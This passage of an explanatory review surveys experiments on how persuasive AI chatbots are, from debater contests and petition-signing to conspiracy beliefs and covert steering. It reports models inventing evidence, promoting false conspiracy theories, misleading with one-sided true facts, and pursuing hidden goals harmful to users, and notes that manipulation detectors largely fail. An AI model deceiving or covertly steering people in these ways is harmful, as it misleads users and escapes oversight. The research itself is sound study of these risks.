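| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues, then did about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

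In each row the AI moved people by about 13 percentage points. The tournament group that faced it was roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people, chosen over four rounds and 9,475 conversations. The debaters included four world champions, and the canvassers, who came from a British fundraising firm, had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters and the tournament group earned bonuses averaging more than £8 per conversation, depending on how they did relative to the AI, and the best four in each expert group won prizes of up to £1,000.

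To check whether the averages hid a few people who were more persuasive than the AI, the researchers estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 laypeople and debaters, counting debaters twice if they later returned for coaching. The most persuasive was a coached debater at 9.9 pp, four points below the AI. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others, so relying on facts does not explain why the humans did worse than the AI.

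Among participants who began opposed to the policy, 48% ended up supporting it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 pp) than among those who knew more (5.4 pp).

Some features of the experiment favored the AI. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text, as a campaign volunteer could, or start typing while their partner was still writing. They were also strangers to their partners. A friend or family doctor has credibility that no debater could build in 14 minutes, and the experiment doesn't show whether an AI would be more persuasive than either.

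### The advantage of speed

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by improving the debaters and slowing down the AI.

For the first attempt, 43 debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and review their own transcripts, which now showed how far each conversation had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in a transcript. Afterward they used 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 pp, which could be due to chance. The gap between them and the AI, measured using AI conversations from the same experiment, shrank from 6.0 pp to 4.1 pp.

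Slowing the AI was more effective. The researchers delayed its replies to roughly match the debaters' speed and told it to write messages about as long as theirs, with a target average of 51 words. Language models don't reliably keep to a word count, so the researchers adjusted the instructed length every day. If *E* is the desired average length, *M* the average so far and *p* the share of conversations already collected, the new target is (*E* − *pM*)/(1 − *p*). For example, if 40% of the conversations are finished and their messages averaged 60 words, the target for the rest is (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 45 words, which brings the final average back to 51.

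Under these limits, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world, but the result suggests that its lead without the limits comes from the length and speed of its replies. The experiment can't separate those two effects because the limits made the replies both shorter and slower.

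Hackenburg and colleagues think longer messages persuade more because they have room for more factual claims. The limits cut the number of claims per conversation, or claim density, from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, differences in claim density accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion, and once the researchers allowed for claim density, AI and human persuaders no longer differed detectably in how persuasive they were. Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

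This evidence is strong but indirect, because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims, and results from Chen and colleagues don't fit it. They told half of their chatbots to persuade with information, the instruction that Hackenburg's team had found most effective in earlier work. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 pp, but GPT-5's fell from 20.4 to 11.0 pp. In their transcripts, conversations full of sources and numbers moved people no more than others did. Conversations in which the chatbot urged a specific action, such as calling a state representative, moved them much more. This is also only a correlation, and the causation may run the other way, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who is already changing their mind.

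### On the telephone

An AI loses much of the advantage of speed when it speaks, because a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud and the listener can't skim. Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, and colleagues there and at Purdue University had an AI telephone about 4,300 US adults in May and June 2025. Participants first answered three questions about government spending on national defense and three about spending on aid to the poor. The researchers then assigned half of them to a call about defense and half to a call about aid (Dolan, 2026, *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*).

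The calls lasted two or three minutes. Software transcribed what the person said, passed it to OpenAI's GPT-4o and read the model's answer aloud in one of 14 synthetic voices, according to a Russian newspaper's account of the study (Век, *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками*, 2026). The AI asked for the person's view and then gave several arguments for the opposite one. On average people moved toward the AI's side, so a spoken conversation can persuade even when it is much shorter than the text ones. Participants knew beforehand that they would be dealing with an AI, although it did not repeat this during the call.

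Busby's team wanted to know why earlier research tends to find women less politically persuasive than men. Men and women differ in voice and often in phrasing, and even a trained actor can't change one while holding the other constant in a live conversation. With an AI, the researchers could change the voice and keep the instructions the same. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive. Participants changed their views more on defense than on aid, and women changed theirs more than men did.

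*The Sound of Persuasion*, the researchers' own summary, also reports that female voices were somewhat less persuasive when they took positions that conflict with gender stereotypes, while male voices were not. This finding came from an exploratory analysis of subgroups, which is more likely than a study's main comparison to show a difference by chance.

### Signatures and money

Rating scales measure only what people think, but a campaign usually needs people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, who talked with an AI for an average of seven minutes about one of ten real petitions. The causes included protecting trees, ending the confinement of mother pigs and letting asylum seekers work. The researchers told the AI to persuade people to sign, but not to reveal that aim. Participants could then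 sign on a separate page with their name and email address, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step.

In the first experiment, run in September 2025, the conversation raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral subject. In the second, run in March 2026, it raised the share by 19.7 points. Only two of the four models in the second experiment were new, and the instructions and some of the petitions had also changed, so the larger effect doesn't show that AI became more persuasive between the experiments. Participants in the first experiment also gave an average of 8 pence more of their bonus to the organization behind the petition.

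The AI's effect on people's opinion of a petition showed no detectable correlation with its effect on whether they signed, either across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment or across eight strategies in the second. With so few points, a moderate correlation could easily have gone unnoticed. In the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion but raised signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. Helping them plan exactly when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and an instruction that let the AI choose among all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

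A likely explanation is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions moved mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already had. Someone who has always disliked the treatment of pigs has little room to move on a rating scale but may never have got around to signing anything. Getting such people to act can help a political campaign as much as converting opponents, and studies that measure only opinions would not detect this effect.

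Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the AI with professional fundraisers, using real money. They worked with AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and recruited 18 of its canvassers to raise money for the same charity by text. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, raised it by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking with the AI, and those who donated gave more. The canvassers were familiar with the cause, but the text format favoured the AI, because much of a street fundraiser's skill lies in stopping people and reading their faces.

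### Whether participants say what researchers want to hear

Someone who has just spent 14 minutes listening to arguments for a policy can guess what the researchers are studying. A few participants may raise their rating to be helpful or polite. Psychologists call this a demand effect. A neutral control conversation doesn't remove it, because people who have chatted about recycling have no similar cue to change their rating.

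The AI's lead over humans is harder to explain as a demand effect. Participants talking with a debater could guess the purpose of the study just as easily, and the researchers had told neither group whether they were talking with a human or an AI. The gap between the fast and slow AIs is also harder to explain this way, since both argued for the same policies but the slower one moved people four points less. For a demand effect to explain these differences, participants' wish to please the researchers would have to grow with the length of the messages. That could happen if a long, fluent argument made the expected answer more obvious, but it seems unlikely.

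Donations and signatures also help distinguish persuasion from politeness, because a participant who is only being polite has to give up money or hand an email address to a campaign group. But the donations were small and came from a bonus the researchers had just given the participants, and some donors may have wanted to look generous. Asking for a larger sum of their own money would be a better test.

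The follow-up described below is the best reply to this objection. Months later, when people had little reason to remember which answer would have pleased the researchers, the groups still differed. Hackenburg and colleagues reasonably conclude that politeness or inattention can't account for everything they measured. But the remaining difference was small. The part that disappeared could have been sincere persuasion that wore off or just politeness, and a follow-up can't show which.

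### Whether anyone would stay without being paid

The experiments do less to address the objection about payment. Participants in the expert study earned about £12 an hour, though most stayed for six turns when they could have left after two. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that conversations of this length are hard to reproduce outside paid surveys, and that people who would never volunteer for one may respond differently.

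The advertisement in Chen and colleagues' experiment raised support for the tuition policy by 13.5 percentage points, while Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising moves vote choices by less than one point. Some of the difference arises because opinions on a single policy are easier to change than votes. Much of the rest probably comes from the experimental setting, where everyone watches the video and answers a question about it immediately, and no opponent replies. If paying people to watch inflates the measured effect of advertisements, it probably inflates that of chatbots too, though this comparison gives only a rough idea of how much.

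*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on experiments that estimated the cost of persuading a voter by chatbot at $48 to $75 and found that traditional campaign methods currently scale up better. Velez and colleagues found little effect from eight weeks of covert steering. Both findings are further reason to read the laboratory results as measuring how far opinions move once people are listening.

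### How much is left after months

Lin and colleagues found that a third of the effect survived a month, but this left most of the year before a typical election unmeasured. The study of what makes chatbots persuasive and the experiments on conspiracy beliefs also ended after one or two months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their expert study. Of the 4,055 people who had discussed a policy, 2,782 rated it again five to ten months after the conversation.

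Among people who returned for the follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead was still detectable, at 1.5 pp. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, so the follow-up gives no sign that opinions changed by a rush of long messages are especially shallow. Some people had feared or hoped they would be, because readers have no time to think of counterarguments. The researchers preregistered the main experiments but not the follow-up, though people returned at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a human.

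About four and a half months after the conversation, participants received another £1 and decided again how much to give. Those who had talked with the AI did not give significantly more than those who had talked with a canvasser.

Elections are similar, because a vote counts in full even if the voter later changes their mind. A conversation the night before polling day could still have most of its immediate effect when the person votes, while one held the previous winter would have almost none left. The danger is therefore greatest in the last days of a campaign, when the other side also has the least time to reply.

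Most of the fading probably happens early. If the shift in opinion kept shrinking by two-thirds every month, as it did in the first month after the election conversations, less than a ten-thousandth of it would remain after ten months. In the expert study, about a seventh still remained. The two studies covered different subjects in different countries, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small part of the change becomes fairly stable. Nobody yet knows whether further conversations would add to that part or only restore what had faded, which matters more than the size of the first effect for people who talk to the same chatbot every day.

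## What makes chatbots persuasive, and whether false claims work as well as true ones

In the contest with expert debaters, the AI lost its lead once it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did, which suggests that the lead came from how much information it could deliver. Hackenburg and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion in their 2025 paper on the levers of persuasion. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues from a list of 707 with one of 19 LLMs. The researchers varied the model's size, post-training, instructions and knowledge of the user to estimate how much each added to its persuasiveness.

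### Size, training, instructions and personal data

The companies that build the largest models also give them elaborate post-training, so comparing large models with small ones would mix the effects of size and post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave freely available models of different sizes the same basic post-training, on 100,000 ordinary conversations. They measured size by the amount of computing used in the original training. Each tenfold increase in computing added 1.8 percentage points to these models' persuasive effect. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size made no detectable difference.

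| Change | Effect without it (pp) | Added effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing in training (trend across all models) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| A reward model choosing each reply, on freely available models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| A reward model choosing each reply, on companies' own models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
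| Personal information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o were about the same size, so the researchers attribute the difference in their persuasiveness to post-training. That difference is larger than the 3.2-point gain that the overall trend predicts from training a model with 100 times as much computing. Nobody outside OpenAI could see what had changed, and the company may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive.

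The reward model in the table predicts how far each of a dozen or more candidate replies would shift the user's opinion. Using it raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 to about 9 points, similar to that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, but this had no detectable effect on persuasiveness. The reward model did little to make companies' own models more persuasive, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

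These results give some support to both fears about who would gain from persuasive AI. A group with little money can make a small model as persuasive as a leading company's recent one. But the largest gain in the table came from a company's private training methods, which outsiders can't copy. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones.

The researchers told each chatbot to use one of eight approaches. The simplest was to be as persuasive as possible, and the most effective was to provide facts and evidence. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two methods with a good reputation among campaigners, did worse than the simplest approach. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds. In deep canvassing, the persuader asks about people's own experiences and listens without judging. Human canvassers may still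 use these methods better than an AI does.

Personal data made the least difference, although it has caused some of the strongest concern, especially after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica boasted of tailoring political messages to voters in 2016. Hackenburg and colleagues included the user's views in the chatbot's instructions, trained models on conversations matched with personal details, and gave the reward model the same details. None of these added more than one point. This may be because the same arguments work on most people. It may also be because a chatbot already responds to whatever the user types, so knowing the user's age and party adds little.

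If that second explanation is right, a conversation should persuade people more than a static message, and in these experiments it did. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved readers 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points more. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which neither customized messages nor deep conversations did better than a single basic argument. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that earlier studies with similar results were smaller and could have missed a difference of three points. It remains unclear whether conversation is more persuasive for topics and formats that the British experiments didn't cover.

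### Why more facts came with more errors

The methods that made chatbots more persuasive all made them state more factual claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight approaches, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 percentage points of persuasion. The number of claims per conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions in the study, and 75% among models that companies had post-trained.

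The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so we know that asking for facts made the chatbots both more informative and more persuasive. But the extra facts may not be what made them more persuasive, because the same instruction may also have changed their tone or made them sound more expert. Chen and colleagues also found that the instruction made GPT-5 less persuasive, which is another reason for caution.

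Most of the claims were accurate. An LLM with access to web search rated 81% of them above 50 on a scale from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the chatbots were less accurate when they were more persuasive. The same version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, and 78% of the time otherwise. Its share of inaccurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points higher than that of its less persuasive predecessor. The reward model also lowered accuracy, but only by about two points.

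Rand told Science News that lies are not more compelling than truth. He attributes the errors to chatbots running out of accurate evidence. If he is right, the errors are a by-product of the search for more facts and do not themselves persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one large model to use fabricated information. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The test was weak because the share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, but a broader comparison supports the result. Conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

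Training models to imitate persuasive conversations made them almost five points more accurate and left their persuasiveness unchanged, so the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't fixed either.

False claims can accumulate even when they are only a by-product of making a chatbot more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive setting of every factor they studied would shift opinions by 15.9 percentage points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, whereas the average chatbot in the study made fewer than six, with 16% inaccurate. That is roughly seven false claims per conversation instead of one. A listener could come away with half a dozen mistaken beliefs, even if they might have reached the same opinion anyway.

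Chatbots probably persuade with more than facts. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote four times as many sentences as human persuaders. The AI also gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands or universities to apply to, and people found it more pleasant to talk to. Practical detail may matter most when the aim is to get someone to act. For example, help with planning increased the number of people who signed petitions.

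### Whether listeners argue back

These explanations all concern what the chatbot writes, while *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on what the listener does. Geoff Tomaino, a marketing researcher at the University of Florida, and his coauthor had people discuss matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They told some participants that their partner was another person and others that it was an AI, but an LLM wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's first opinion.

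People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly and were more persuaded. They used words like "but" and "however" less often and gave fewer reasons for their own view. Tomaino proposes that arguing makes people think of more reasons for what they already believe, which strengthens the belief, so people who argue less are easier to persuade.

People argue less with a machine apparently because they doubt they can change its mind. In pilot studies they rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, often because they thought its position was hard-coded or that it couldn't really hold an opinion. Arguing is less satisfying when the other side can't be persuaded. Tomaino and his coauthor tested this explanation in three ways. When they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, people argued with it more and its advantage shrank. The same happened when they asked participants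 to try to persuade their partner. When participants read a message they couldn't answer, the AI label no longer gave any advantage.

The assumption that an AI won't change its position has some basis. MIT Sloan describes a study of Boston Consulting Group employees who questioned a language model's advice on a business case. The model repeated its position and defended it more forcefully the harder they challenged it.

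Other studies have found that it makes little or no difference whether people think they are talking to a machine. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment in which a chatbot reduced such beliefs whether or not people recognized it as an AI. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Tech Policy Press) likewise found little evidence that ChatGPT's identity as a source explained its influence. The subject matter may explain why the studies' results differ. Anyone can think of reasons for exercising in the evening, so it matters whether people hold back from arguing, but they may have no reply to unfamiliar evidence about the moon landing.

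When people argue less with an AI, its influence can therefore grow, but it can also persuade without this advantage. The AI beat the expert debaters even though nobody had told participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. This matters, according to Tech Policy Press, because an effect that relied on people considering AI objective could disappear as AI's reputation changed. If the messages themselves persuade, almost anyone can use them cheaply, including to spread false claims.

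### Arguing for and against the same conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that chatbots can correct false beliefs comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with evidence against that particular theory. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months, according to eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying'*. This was surprising because influential theories held that such beliefs serve psychological needs and so resist evidence. The researchers suggested that earlier attempts had failed because the evidence wasn't convincing enough or didn't address the believer's own reasons.

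The AI in that experiment argued only against conspiracy theories, so the result couldn't show whether being right had helped it persuade people. To find out, Costello and colleagues had chatbots argue both sides in four experiments with 3,996 American adults, reported in their 2026 paper.

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained what made them believe and doubt it. The researchers kept only people who rated the theory's truth between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that promoted the theory or one that debunked it. Using undecided people made the comparison fair, because believers who heard the case against a theory would have differed in many other ways from skeptics who heard the case for it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, with the rest in between.

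In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o from which researchers had removed nearly all the safeguards. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. When the chatbot promoted a conspiracy theory, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points, and when it debunked one, belief fell by 12.1. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. Both kinds of conversation also had some effect on belief in conspiracy theories that weren't discussed.

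The experiment had no control group, because earlier studies with the same method had found almost no change in people who talked about something unrelated. This matters little for the main conclusion, since the two groups ended up about 25 points apart, but it does matter for judging which side did better. If people had drifted toward belief by one point on their own, the true effects would be 12.6 points for promoting and 13.1 for debunking. The experiment therefore shows that false claims can work about as well as true ones in these conditions, but it does not establish which are slightly more persuasive.

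The averages also don't show that debunking produced more large shifts in belief. It moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promoting. The promoting chatbot seems to have persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while the debunking chatbot persuaded a smaller number to reject it altogether. This may be because a single fact can sometimes refute a theory, whereas a suggestive fact only makes it more likely.

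People liked the chatbot better when it misled them. They rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and said it told them more that was new to them. They also found it less adversarial, perhaps because it encouraged a suspicion they already had. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and slightly more after the misleading one. A company that tracked only user satisfaction would not have detected the problem.

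Afterward, the researchers told everyone in the promoting group that the AI might have given them false information. A second chatbot, with access to the whole transcript, then rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19 points and ended about six points lower than before the experiment. One participant began at 49 on the theory that the government uses aircraft trails to control behavior, rose to 99 after GPT-4o invented evidence for it, and fell to 10 after the correction. In the fourth experiment, people whose theories had been debunked also got a correction, and the effect of the debunking remained, so corrections did more than reverse whatever the first conversation had done.

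Encouragingly, this suggests that such beliefs do not take hold firmly, at least in the first few minutes. Outside an experiment, though, a person would get the same correction only if they learned that a chatbot had misled them and then sat through a point-by-point rebuttal. Telling participants that they had probably heard false claims also gave them a strong hint about which answers the researchers now expected.

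The second experiment, with 814 people, used the ordinary GPT-4o with its safeguards in place. It argued for conspiracy theories as readily as the altered model, in 97% of conversations, and this raised belief by 11.9 points, while debunking lowered belief by 12.9 points. The ordinary model wrote about 1,250 words per conversation and the altered one about 820, but both made around 13 specific claims. The two models had similar effects, which fits the idea that people respond more to the number of claims than to the amount of text.

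### Telling the model to be truthful

For the third experiment, Costello and colleagues kept the ordinary GPT-4o but instructed it to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but promoting raised it by only 4.55 points. The share of clearly false claims made by the promoting chatbot fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

Part of the drop from 11.9 to 4.55 points came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. Belief fell by 14.4 points among those participants. In the remaining conversations, the model promoted the theory and raised belief by nearly 8 points, 64% of its previous effect. By rough arithmetic, this weaker persuasion accounts for a little over half of the drop, and the failed conversations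 account for the rest. Costello and colleagues put more weight on the failed conversations in their own explanation.

The absence of false claims doesn't easily explain why promotion was less persuasive when the model was told to be truthful. In the first two experiments, even the most accurate quarter of the promoting conversations raised belief by about 11 points, nearly as much as the rest. The instruction may also have led the model to admit doubts or mention the other side. The researchers did not preregister this experiment and recruited its participants separately, so comparing it with the earlier ones is less reliable than comparing groups within a single experiment. The gap between promoting and debunking under the new instruction doesn't have that problem, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the two groups.

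In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked with one of four newer models. The models had their usual safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the models were instructed to promote the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it complied | Claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
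| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, which shows that a powerful model can refuse to mislead people without a special reminder from the user. The other three models complied nearly every time, so ordinary safeguards do not guarantee refusal. Of those three, Claude had the smallest share of false claims but still raised belief the most. This fits the view that false claims are no more persuasive than true ones, though three models are too few to prove it.

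When the same three models debunked theories, they lowered belief by 17 to 25 points. All of these effects are larger than GPT-4o's. The newer models also wrote twice as much as GPT-4o, about 2,600 words per conversation.

When the researchers pooled the four experiments, they found that people who said they trusted AI changed their views more in whichever direction the chatbot argued, and people who used it often changed theirs less. Political views, age and religion made no reliable difference. Jillian Fisher, who studies AI and society at the University of Washington, told Science News that she had found something similar in her own work, where people who knew more about AI were harder to persuade. She suggests that knowing chatbots make mistakes might protect people. It could also be that people who are confident in their own judgment take up AI sooner and are slower to change their minds.

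### What people were willing to post

True claims did have a clear advantage over false ones in what people would share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would publicly support the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22.2 points. After a conversation in favor of the theory, the share who would support it rose by less than nine points with Claude or Grok and four with Gemini. All three increases could be due to chance. In conversations where the chatbot followed its instructions, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as promoting did.

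Changes in belief don't explain this, because the two kinds of conversation changed beliefs by about the same amount. Debunking even changed the posts of people whose own belief had not fallen. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when they might spread something false, because being caught would harm their reputation. Someone who has come to suspect that the government is hiding something may not share that suspicion until they are more certain.

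The posts were imaginary because the researchers didn't want to spread more conspiracy theories. Some participants may have been embarrassed to tell a researcher that they would share such a post. Even so, the result suggests a limit on how far a misleading chatbot's influence would spread from person to person.

A truth advantage could also weaken over time. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, is broadly optimistic about persuasion by facts but raises the risk that, if facts persuade, people with an interest in the outcome will try to get suitable ones into the models, by inventing them or by influencing the institutions that produce them. Stafford answers that some corruption is not complete corruption, and that people would come to trust a model less if it repeated made-up facts. The second point is less reassuring, at least in the short run, because Costello and colleagues'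 participants trusted AI more after it had lied to them.

### Misleading with true statements

GPT-4o raised belief in theories that were almost all false, even when it was told to be truthful. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, as the landlord did when his visitor asked about the damp. A chatbot could tell someone worried about aircraft trails that governments have seeded clouds to make rain, that the US Army once sprayed particles over American cities to see how they would spread, and that some trails do linger for hours. These facts are all true, but they don't show that airliners are spraying chemicals to control people. A listener who hears only these facts might still begin to wonder.

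Choosing which true facts to mention can greatly change what a listener concludes. Suppose a bridge has collapsed and 20 known facts bear on the cause, six that fit sabotage and 14 that fit rust. Suppose also that the facts are independent and that each is twice as likely to turn up under the explanation it fits as under the other. Someone who starts with even odds and hears all 20 should multiply the odds of sabotage by 2⁶ × (½)¹⁴ = 1/256, which makes its probability about 0.4%. If a chatbot mentions only the six facts that fit sabotage, the same calculation multiplies the odds by 2⁶ = 64, which makes the probability over 98%. A fact-checker who went through the chatbot's claims one at a time would find them all true.

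Listeners go wrong by treating the six facts as a fair sample. Almost any theory has six facts in its favor, so hearing them from someone determined to find them should count for very little. To discount them, people have to notice that the chatbot is choosing facts to suit one side. Participants in the first experiment didn't seem to notice, since they rated the promoting and debunking chatbots as about equally unbiased.

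The same arithmetic may help explain why claim density matters so much, since each additional fact on one side multiplies the odds again. It also means that the conversations in these studies were at least as misleading as their accuracy scores suggest, and possibly more so. Hackenburg and colleagues classed 81% of claims as accurate, but that figure includes claims that were true but one-sided, and every chatbot in their study argued for one side.

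To catch this kind of misleading argument, a checker has to judge whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence, including what the chatbot left out. That requires knowing the subject, and on many political questions people disagree about which facts matter. Conspiracy theories are easier because the right conclusion is usually clear. GPT-5.2 argued against false theories instead of building the best true-sounding case for them, so it seems to have worked from the right conclusion. It is much less clear what a model should do when someone asks for the case for a higher minimum wage, because that person wants a one-sided answer.

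### Advice with a hidden motive

In all of these experiments, the persuasion was overt. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied covert steering in conversations about everyday advice. The 1,035 participants, from the United States and Britain, each picked a question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns.

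The researchers gave some participants a chatbot with a hidden goal that would harm the user, such as making a lonely person depend on it or steering a cautious saver toward risky investments. A second group's chatbot had a hidden goal that would benefit the user, and a third group's had none. The researchers also instructed the chatbots with hidden goals to use tactics such as guilt, flattery or a sense of urgency. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement, such as the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

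A harmful motive roughly doubled the odds that someone would move toward the harmful belief. For example, if 20% of people would otherwise have moved that way, doubling the odds would raise that to 33%. Shen and colleagues also report that people's ratings changed by about 16 points on average, but this figure counts movement in either direction, and the typical net change was close to zero. The 16 points can't be compared with the 13.6 points in the conspiracy experiment, which measure average movement toward the chatbot's side.

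The researchers also tested whether existing tools for detecting manipulation could identify which conversations had changed people's beliefs. They applied nine scores from earlier work, covering traits such as deception, unfairness and manipulative tactics. Eight had no detectable relation to how much people's beliefs changed. The ninth, a simple rating of how persuasive the conversation was overall, had a correlation of only 0.14. A gentle suggestion that no detector would flag can change someone's mind more than a conversation full of guilt and flattery.

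LLMs did better when the researchers gave them the transcript and asked them to predict the person's final rating. The change they predicted correlated with the actual change at 0.38 to 0.46. Information about the person's background and personality barely improved the predictions, which fits the small benefit Hackenburg and colleagues got from personal data. A company or regulator could use such a model to choose which conversations to review, but it is wrong too often to judge any single conversation.

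The researchers avoided high-stakes subjects for ethical reasons, so the experiment was milder than some real situations. But it also made influence easier in other ways, because people had to stay for at least five turns, rated their belief as soon as the conversation ended, and always asked about something that suited the chatbot's motive.

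## Whether chatbots change opinions in everyday use

People who use a chatbot for their own purposes choose the subjects themselves. Even if the chatbot were secretly built to promote a campaign's views, they might go months without mentioning anything the campaign cares about.

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Across a population, the average change in opinion is roughly the share of people who receive the message multiplied by the average change among them. Suppose 5% of voters had one overt conversation like those in the contest with expert persuaders, where the AI moved people 12.9 percentage points. Average opinion among all voters would move by 0.05 × 12.9, or about 0.65 points. Once the effect had fallen to 1.9 points, as it did in the contest within five to ten months, the average change would be about 0.1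 points.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues set out to measure both steps. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and invited them to use an AI assistant the team had built. The assistant ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. For the first four weeks, participants did small paid tasks, such as planning a trip, to get used to the assistant. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

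The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the assistant now had hidden instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone. It was to do this briefly, and only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or savings. Another 1,106 people kept the unmodified assistant. The remaining 632 also kept it, but at the end they had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI, like those in earlier experiments. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

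The team chose UBI because they expected opinions on it to be easy to move. Few Americans have firm views about it, politicians from both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. AI companies might also have a reason to promote it. OpenResearch, a nonprofit chaired by Sam Altman, has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

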